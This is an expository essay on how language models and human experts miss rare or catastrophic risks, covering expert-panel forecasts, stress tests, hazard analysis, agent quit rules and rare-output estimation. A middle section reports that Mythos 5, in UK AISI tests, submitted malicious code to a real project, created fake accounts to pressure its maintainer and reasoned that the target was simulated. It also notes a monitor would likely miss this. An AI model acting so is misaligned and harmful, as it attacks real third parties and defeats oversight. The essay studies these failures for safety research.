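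Lorenz and Fritz also tested the panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks and asked the models to estimate it from the other agents' results. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by only 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. But across all five models tested, the plausible ranges contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The ranges had no stated confidence level, so we can't say exactly how often they should have contained the true rate, but 39% is low for ranges meant to cover every plausible value.

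Discussion between the simulated experts sometimes removed a correct minority view. According to the background sheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. When asked about the average ransom, the human experts took the question to be about victims who pay. In each model's panel, four of the five simulated experts instead started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. The fifth member of the Claude panel first answered $575,000, but cut this to $275,000 after the mediator said it was far above the average. The fifth member of the GPT-5.1 panel kept its figure and explained why the others' were lower. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all the simulated experts started within 6% of $550,000.

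This was a misreading, but the same process could remove a disaster that only one panellist had raised. Operators can avoid losing it by keeping the first-round answers. Using different models also preserves more disagreement than giving one model different expert roles. Different roles played by one model differed by 2.4 percentage points before discussion and 0.5 after it, while the same role played by different models differed by 4.8 before and 4.4 after.

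### What the experts and models wrote

Lorenz and Fritz had another model, GPT-5.5, sort 1,862 written explanations from the ransomware exercise by the kinds of reasoning they contained. The table gives the share of explanations that contained each kind:

| Reasoning | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses real uncertainty | 65.8% | 94.8% | 30.6% |
| Discusses the shape of the distribution | 1.9% | 13.8% | 0.4% |
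| Names a technical limit on the attackers | 25.3% | 80.4% | 62.4% |
| Names another limit, such as law enforcement | 13.7% | 41.8% | 34.0% |

The human experts almost never wrote about the shape of a distribution, yet their panel was the one whose ranges implied heavy tails. GPT-5.1 hedged in nearly every explanation, partly because it wrote about three times as much as the experts. Whether a forecaster hedges is therefore poor evidence of how much probability they gave to extreme outcomes.

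Both models were much more likely than people to name limits that would hold the attackers back. Claude Opus 4.1 named these limits often and still predicted 175 attackers, though a focus on limits could make a reasoner neglect the worst cases. After controlling for the panel and the question, Lorenz and Fritz found that all the kinds of reasoning together explained only about 2% more of the variation in the estimates.

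The explanations were also incomplete records of the models' reasoning. Claude's reasoning traces contained the $165,000 calculation, but its written explanations never mentioned it. A danger missing from an explanation might also appear in the trace. Even if the explanations had been complete, the sorting couldn't show how often the models overlooked a disaster, because it didn't record which possible events each explanation mentioned.

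### Recessions as severe as the prompt

Banks use stress tests to estimate how much they would lose in a crisis. The revised version of *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (Soleimani, 2025) used a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, to write 838 usable crisis scenarios for the G7 economies. Each scenario included figures for growth, inflation and interest rates. A separate program, the risk translator, converted these figures into losses on an investment portfolio.

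The study uses two standard measures of loss. Value at risk, at the level used here, is the loss that the portfolio exceeds 5% of the time. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in that worst 5%. Dividing the second by the first shows how heavy the tail is:

| Source of losses | Conditional value at risk ÷ value at risk |
|---|---|
| Historical returns | 1.86 |
| Scenarios that shift average returns | 1.15 |
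| Scenarios that change only volatility | 1.23 |

The scenarios made the 5% loss on the main portfolio about four times as large as in the historical data, but the losses beyond it were proportionally less extreme. Soleimani concludes that the system shifts the mean but not the tail.

The thin tail comes from the risk translator, not the language model. The translator draws returns from a bell curve, and any bell curve centred on zero has a ratio of about 1.25, whatever scenario the model writes. Shifting the curve towards losses lowers the ratio further.

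The model itself supplied the size of the recession, but took it mostly from the prompt. Each prompt included a range for the fall in growth and an instruction not to default to the middle, yet the model's averages were within 0.2 percentage points of the middle of each range. The average shortfall was 3.85 points with the ranges, and the recessions became 1.6 points milder when Soleimani removed them. The ten most damaging scenarios all came from one prompt about a financial crisis spreading from emerging markets.

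This is some evidence that a model that chooses the severity itself picks less severe outcomes than a risk analyst would. But the analyst's ranges aren't necessarily correct, and the prompts supplied the type of crisis, so the model didn't have to think of one. Soleimani had also switched off the model's reasoning. A practical response is for people to set the severity and have the model work out how such a crisis might unfold.

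### Assumptions the analysis depends on

An analysis can also mislead because of an unexamined assumption. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write programs that predict risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In the child-welfare task, hotline staff need to know how likely a child is to come to harm if nobody investigates. The records include many children whom investigators had helped. A program trained on all the records can therefore rate similar children as low-risk and recommend leaving them without help.

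When the prompt gave no hint of this problem, the six earlier models never dealt with it in their programs for child welfare or healthcare. Five newer models, released by September 2026, dealt with it in 23% of child-welfare programs and 2% of healthcare programs. When the prompt described in ordinary language how past decisions had affected outcomes, the newer models handled the problem correctly in 448 of 450 programs across the three subjects. They clearly had the knowledge but often didn't use it unprompted. The strong claim predicts this pattern for rare disasters, although this problem isn't rare.

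In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses without a hint (86 responses), the explanation mentioned the problem but the program didn't solve it. Of these, 63 included a warning that the program did not predict what would happen without an investigation. A user could have asked for a better program after reading the warning, but running the code as written would have produced misleading predictions.

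One solution is to train the program only on children whom nobody investigated. This works only if, among other things, staff did not use unrecorded signs of danger to choose which children with similar records to investigate. If they investigated the children who sounded frightened on the phone, the remaining children were safer than their records suggest, and the program will underestimate the risk.

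When prompted to use this solution, the earlier models named at least one such assumption in 2.4% of the responses that implemented it correctly, and the newer models did so in 21.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than the rest in child welfare, naming one in 29 of 30 responses. These figures cover only the models' responses, so an assumption might have appeared in a reasoning trace. The prompt also specified the method, which may have made explaining its assumptions seem unnecessary. Zhang and Coston didn't give human analysts the same task, so their results can't show whether people would have done better.

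### Lists of hazards

Engineers have several systematic ways to look for hazards:

- Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system part by part and asks how each part could fail and what would follow.
- A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each quantity in a process, such as flow or pressure.
- System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for commands that could be unsafe even if every part works as designed.

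In STPA, an analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe: nobody gives it; someone gives it when it is dangerous; it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it stops too soon or lasts too long. The analyst then works out what could lead to each unsafe case. With 20 commands, there can be 80 unsafe cases and 320 ways to reach them, so engineers have reason to want help.

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's braking system and asked it for 50 unsafe commands and 50 scenarios that could lead to a loss. Reviewers rated 78% of the unsafe commands and 98% of the scenarios correct and useful. In earlier studies the paper cites, about half or fewer of a model's suggestions were correct.

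The 98% overstates how useful the scenarios were. The prompt included hazards from other systems in the textbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those hazards, such as a satellite failing to collect scientific data. The reviewers rated all 22 correct and useful, though they are of no use to an engineer working on aircraft brakes.

The ratings can't show what the model left out. To measure omissions, researchers need to compare the model's list with an independent one. If experts list 20 hazards and the model lists 25, with 15 in common, the model has missed five of the experts' hazards and added ten of its own. Someone must then judge whether those ten are mistakes or real dangers that the experts missed.

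Experts can miss obvious links between hazards and losses. In another test, GPT-4o matched hazards from the textbook to the losses they could cause. For a radiotherapy machine, it linked the exposure of someone other than the patient to physical injury of a patient or anyone else. The textbook had left out this obvious link, so a comparison with its answers counted the link as an error.

### Making the search systematic

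Guide words can lead an analyst to a danger that nobody has thought of first. Applying "less" to the size of last night's backup leads directly to the 3-gigabyte file. In STPA, asking when restoring a backup would be dangerous could lead an analyst to the case where a corrupt backup overwrites good records.

A model can skip some combinations if its prompt only lists the guide words. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that prevents this for STPA. The tool creates an empty slot for every combination of a command and one of the four questions, and the model must fill each slot with an unsafe command or explain why the question doesn't apply. If the model wrongly dismisses a danger, a reviewer can read its explanation and challenge it.

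However, the model still writes the list of commands freely, and the tool creates slots only for commands on that list. If the model leaves out restoring the backup, the tool creates no slots for it, and a full set of answers could give an engineer false confidence.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) searches for outcomes with a logic program instead of a language model. An analyst describes the starting situation and the rules for what events can happen. The program then finds every outcome that a limited number of events can lead to and gives one story for each. It doesn't rank the stories by likelihood, so familiar outcomes get no priority over strange ones.

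In one test, the program started from relations between six countries in January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Its eight stories included wars within five of the 15 possible pairs of countries, including all three pairs that went to war by January 2026. Five pairs chosen at random would include those three about 2% of the time. In a second test, on shipping, the program found the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

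The starting data came from 2021, but the researchers published the system in 2026, so knowledge of what had happened could have influenced their rules. The program also can't find an event that the rules don't allow. By default, each action in a story must either serve the interests of whoever takes it, directly or through later events, or respond to someone else's action. Each accident must lead to a later action. These requirements make the stories more coherent, but unless the analyst switches them off, they could exclude pointless blunders and accidents that nobody responds to.

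### Panels of people and models

People and models may overlook different things, so combining their lists could cover more dangers than either list alone. Their estimates can also be far apart, as the ransomware study shows, and a mixed panel would at least reveal the disagreement. Lorenz and Fritz mention earlier work with a mixed Delphi panel, in which models' ratings of future scenarios agreed moderately with people's but were more positive. This difference is a reason not to let the models' ratings decide which scenarios the panel discusses.

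Whether people list risks before or after seeing a model's list is likely to matter. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised experiment in which expert data analysts worked with AI agents that researchers had instructed to favour particular methods. The analysts followed the agent's preference in 86% of choices. Doctors also seldom reached the right diagnosis when it was missing from a model's list. If the engineer's colleagues write down their worries before they see the assistant's list, they are less likely to forget the backup when it is missing from that list.

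## Consequences for assessing catastrophic risk from AI systems

When an assistant only gives advice, an engineer can still notice an omission, such as a missing backup step, before acting on it. An agent, which is a language model that carries out a task itself by running commands and sending messages, may cause damage before anyone reads its reasoning. Omissions by people matter too, because developers can test only for harmful behaviour that somebody has thought of, and an argument that a catastrophe is very unlikely depends on how completely it lists the ways the catastrophe could happen.

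### Giving agents a way to stop

One simple remedy for an agent that overlooks dangers is to tell it when to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models, counting one twice because it was run with and without reasoning. The agents worked in ToolEmu, a simulated environment where another language model makes up the result of each command. The 144 scenarios involve tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The user's request is always harmless but leaves out something important. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to grant delivery access to Alice Smith, and an agent that goes ahead on ambiguous information may give access to the wrong person.

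The researchers ran each model with three prompts. The first gave no explicit option to quit, and the second told the model that it could quit at any time. The third required it to quit in certain situations, such as when it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another language model scored each run for safety and helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 3.

On average, offering the option raised safety by 0.17. The rules for quitting raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Individual models varied a lot:

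| Model | Safety, no option | Safety, option only | Safety, rules | Runs it quit under the rules | Change in helpfulness under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | 72% | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.87 | 58% | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 12% | −0.06 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 6% | +0.07 |
| Qwen 3 32B with reasoning | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 8% | +0.03 |
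| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 8% | +0.09 |

The overall averages combine two groups of models that responded differently to the rules. For the proprietary models, the rules raised safety by 0.64 and lowered helpfulness by about 0.10. For the open models, most of which rarely quit, safety rose by only 0.15 and helpfulness hardly changed.

The drawback would probably be greater in ordinary use, because every ToolEmu scenario centers on a risk. An agent that took the rule about negative consequences literally would quit almost any task, since nobody can rule out every bad result of, say, a database migration. Suppose one task in 100 is dangerous, and an agent quits 72% of the dangerous tasks and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 tasks, it would quit 72 dangerous ones and 990 harmless ones, so about 93% of the tasks it quit would be harmless.

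The rules didn't name specific dangers, yet several models became much safer, so they could evidently recognise many of the dangers once they had a reason to look. Under the first prompt, they may have overlooked these dangers, or noticed them and carried on because the user had asked for the task. The second explanation is closer to what Bonagiri and colleagues call a "compulsion to act". The agents wrote down a thought before each action, so counting the thoughts that mention the danger would help to distinguish the two explanations.

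Qwen 3 32B was safer with reasoning than without it under all three prompts. This fits the claim that longer reasoning brings up more dangers, but the result comes from only one model, which also did the scoring.

### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most severe case as an attempted supply-chain attack, an attack that hides malicious code in software other people rely on. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

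Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the simulation. It may have attacked because it didn't know that real people were involved. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation. An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, because it can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted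 up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. With a "DO NOT ATTACK" section added as well, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

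Mythos 5 could conceive of harming a real person, since its answers to direct questions mentioned such harm. Its summary contained the relevant facts, and it could draw the right conclusion from them, but it didn't apply that conclusion while working on the task, where the attack rate stayed the same as the researchers added evidence. A direct question can itself hint at a danger, but that doesn't fully explain the answers, because they changed with the added evidence.

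The reasoning traces sometimes omit possible harm and sometimes mention it but discount it. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs that ended in an attack included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In one of these, Mythos 5 noted that a real user was active in a discussion thread but called the situation "presumably staged". In the remaining runs, the traces didn't mention such harm, though the models may have considered it without writing it down.

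Harm to the maintainer was a likely result of the attack, so this is evidence about severe outcomes rather than unlikely ones. Järviniemi and colleagues instead suggest that Mythos 5 used a form of "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that let it finish the task.

Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project and often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. If the file is equally likely under both explanations, then by Bayes' theorem it doesn't change their relative odds. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would have also supported the opposite conclusion in some cases. The evidence about what caused this pattern is indirect, because the researchers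 had little information about how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic found similar "biased reasoning" in separate incidents, where its Claude models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.

If this explanation is right, agents will tend to leave out considerations that would stop the task, whether likely or unlikely. A list of rare dangers would then miss much of the problem.

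Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven models tested in the reconstructed incident often attacked despite answering that this would harm real people. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, though Astra usually stated that its tool results were fabricated. The other six did so in at most 8% of runs. GPT-5.5 never did, but it mainly gave practical obstacles as its reasons for stopping, so this doesn't show that it had considered the harm. Claude Opus 5.5 never did either, and it mainly reasoned that an attack would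 be harmful or out of bounds. But the newer Claude models more often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, which may have made them more careful.

Reading the traces might not have prevented the attack. When Anthropic reviewed a similar incident, it found that one of its automated monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning made the actions seem justified. AISI has therefore tightened the isolation of its tests, which can prevent harm even when an agent overlooks the risk.

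### Estimating how often a model produces a rare harmful output

Some harmful outputs are too rare to find by ordinary testing. If a model produces one in every 10 million replies, a test of a million replies will miss it about 90% of the time. A service that answers a billion requests a day would produce it about 100 times daily.

Importance sampling can help a reasoner find severe outcomes, and it can also help developers find rare harmful outputs. Developers sample replies from a version of the model altered to produce the harmful output more often. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful reply as before, by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, and give harmless replies a weight of zero. The average weight across all the replies estimates how often the original model produces the harmful output.

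Suppose a harmful reply can take two forms. The original model writes the first once in a million replies and the second nine times in a million, so the total risk is 10 in a million. The altered version writes the first 20% of the time and the second 5% of the time. A typical set of 100 replies from the altered version contains 20 of the first form, each with a weight of 0.000005, and five of the second, each with a weight of 0.00018. The weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by 100 gives the correct total of 10 in a million. With ordinary sampling, the developers would need about 300,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply.

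But if the altered version never writes the second form, the estimate falls to one in a million, which is ten times too low, and the mistake can't be detected from the samples.

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a much narrower problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated how often a random input would make a small model rank a chosen token first. One of their methods searched for inputs that triggered the token and weighted them as above. Another extrapolated from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. The search was more accurate, and both methods beat ordinary sampling.

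*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found weaknesses in both methods for tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no input that produces the token, so it estimates a probability of exactly zero. The activation method splits each activation into two parts and recombines them across examples, turning 1,000 real examples into a million artificial ones. It assumes the parts are independent, which they may not be, and it tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

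Parulekar and Liu's alternative divides the rare event into stages:

P(event) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(event | last stage)

A one-in-a-billion event could be reached in nine stages, with one case in ten passing each stage. The method keeps the cases that come closest to triggering the token, makes new variations of them, and repeats. Estimating the probability of each stage takes far fewer samples than waiting for the whole event to occur.

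No method was best for every purpose. When overestimates and underestimates mattered about equally, the method with stages did better on two of three small models and about equally well on the third. When underestimates mattered much more, the older activation method could do better because its errors tended to be overestimates. A developer checking for catastrophic behaviour might well prefer the activation method if they can tolerate false alarms.

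*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* extends the approach from single tokens to complete replies. It uses a model with 8 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, and asks how often the model writes something very difficult to read. The researchers score every text with a readability formula φ, then sample from an altered distribution:

altered probability ∝ e^(−λφ) × original probability

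The number λ controls how strongly the sampling favours unusual scores. The sampler repeatedly cuts a story, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that produces this altered distribution. Combining samples from several values of λ gives an estimate for the original model.

The same paper describes work by Jones and colleagues (2025) on larger models, Claude 3 and 3.5, which estimated rare-event probabilities on a small set of test prompts and extrapolated them to a much larger set, like the prompts a model receives in public use. Better estimates for individual prompts could therefore improve forecasts for a whole service.

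All of these methods require a definition of the rare event in advance. Wu and Hilton had to choose a token, and the children's-story experiment needed a readability score. A developer who measures how often a model writes malicious code will learn nothing about how often it creates fake accounts to pressure a maintainer, unless the definition includes that too. A broader definition, such as "any serious harm to a third party", would cover more cases, but somebody would have to recognise each case as harmful. A very low measured probability is therefore evidence only about the harms included in the measurement.

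### Arguments that a catastrophe is improbable

A safety analysis may combine such measurements into a very small total risk. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) point out that the argument behind a tiny probability may itself be wrong, and that the chance of this can be much larger than the probability it supports. They split the probability of a catastrophe X according to whether the argument is sound:

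P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their paper, A means that the argument is sound. For a risk analysis built from scenarios, we can read A as "the list of scenarios is complete". Suppose the analysis puts the risk at one in a million, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the list is incomplete, and the risk is 1% if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The total is about 11 in a million, and roughly ten of those 11 come from the chance that the list is incomplete. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

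| Risk if the list is complete | Chance that it is incomplete | Risk if it is incomplete | Total risk per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 11.0 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10.0 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2.0 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 1.1 |

Cutting the risk from the listed scenarios by a factor of a thousand reduces the total risk by only about 9%. Searching for missing scenarios could reduce the total much more. As the last row shows, the total also depends heavily on the risk if the list is incomplete, which is the hardest number to justify. A missing scenario may be harmless, so an incomplete list doesn't by itself imply a high risk.

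The 1 in 1,000 figure is generous. No list of scenarios is complete, so A has to mean that the missing scenarios don't add significantly to the risk. Even experts with a strong physical theory can get this wrong. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, expected an explosion of about 6 megatons because they had treated lithium-7, one form of lithium in the bomb, as practically inert. But the lithium-7 contributed to the reaction, the explosion reached about 15 megatons, and fallout spread to inhabited islands.

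If analysts use language models to write or check a list of risk scenarios, the models can affect the chance that the list is incomplete. Suppose two models each miss an important scenario in 10% of analyses. Both miss it in only 1% of analyses if their omissions are independent, but in 10% if they always miss the same scenarios. In the latter case, the second check makes analysts more confident in the list without making omissions less likely. Analysts also should not rely on a panel of simulated experts to estimate the remaining risk, because such panels sometimes assign less probability to extreme outcomes than human experts do.

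### What to do about unlisted scenarios

One response is to search for hazards more systematically. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied system-theoretic process analysis to a published outline of a safety argument for an AI agent. The safeguards in that outline are supposed to work even if the agent tries to get around them. Mylius listed ways the system's commands could become unsafe and traced some back to possible causes. He concludes that the method can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and could help check existing safety measures for gaps.

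In the Mythos 5 incident, described in UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July. One command in such a test is "stop the agent", and an analyst using STPA would ask what happens if it comes too late. An agent with internet access may already have contacted people outside the test. The analyst might have missed this possibility, which is easy to see afterwards, if the diagram had ended at the edge of the simulated network and so left out the maintainer.

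Systematic analysis can add risks to a list, but it doesn't give the probability of the risks still missing. Analysts who need that number often ask experts. The fault tree experiments suggest that experts given a list of risks ending in "other" will put too little probability on "other". Analysts can reduce this problem by collecting the experts' own scenarios before showing them a list, but they still can't check the final estimate against a record of past AI catastrophes.

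Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that published probabilities of human extinction caused by AI are subjective judgments that only look precise. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events or by deriving it from a well-tested theory, but in their view neither method is available here. A good record on ordinary forecasts doesn't solve the problem, because it is weak evidence of skill at forecasting events that are very rare or have never happened.

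The argument-error formula is open to the same objection. The 1% risk it uses if the list is incomplete could just as easily be 0.01%, which would reduce the total from 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million. But rejecting the formula would not make the original estimate of one in a million more reliable, since that estimate depends on the list including everything important. The formula is more useful for finding which assumption most affects the result than for producing a number to put in a law.

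Some decisions don't require a precise probability. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a safeguard would halve its probability. If the safeguard costs $100,000, it is worth buying whenever the risk is above 0.2 in a million, so it is worth buying at either of the disputed estimates, 1.1 or 11 in a million. If it costs $1 million, the threshold is 2 in a million, which falls between those estimates, so the decision depends on which is closer to the truth, and nobody can check that. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for costly or restrictive policies that depend on such an estimate.

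Assessors can also overcorrect for overlooked outcomes. Naming specific cases can raise people's estimates even when they have learned nothing new, and detailed stories about AI disasters could have this effect. Each added detail should make a story less likely. If a scenario needs five steps and each has a 50% chance given the earlier ones, the whole scenario has a probability of about 3%, but a reader who finds every step plausible may assign it a much higher one.

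One precaution is to describe the ways a catastrophe could be avoided in as much detail as the ways it could happen. In terms of support theory, suppose disaster has a support of 10 and safety a support of 990, which gives disaster a probability of 1%. If a list of vivid disasters doubles the support for disaster, the estimate rises to about 2%. If an equally specific list of safeguards and ways an attack could fail also doubles the support for safety, the estimate returns to 1%. This removes an imbalance in the presentation, but the original 1% could still be wrong.

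Analysts can also use a scenario to choose a check before anyone estimates how likely the scenario is. For example, a testing institute that lists "the agent contacts a real software maintainer" as a possible outcome can block connections to outside services, then try to reach one from inside the test. The result shows whether the block works, however likely the staff think the scenario is.
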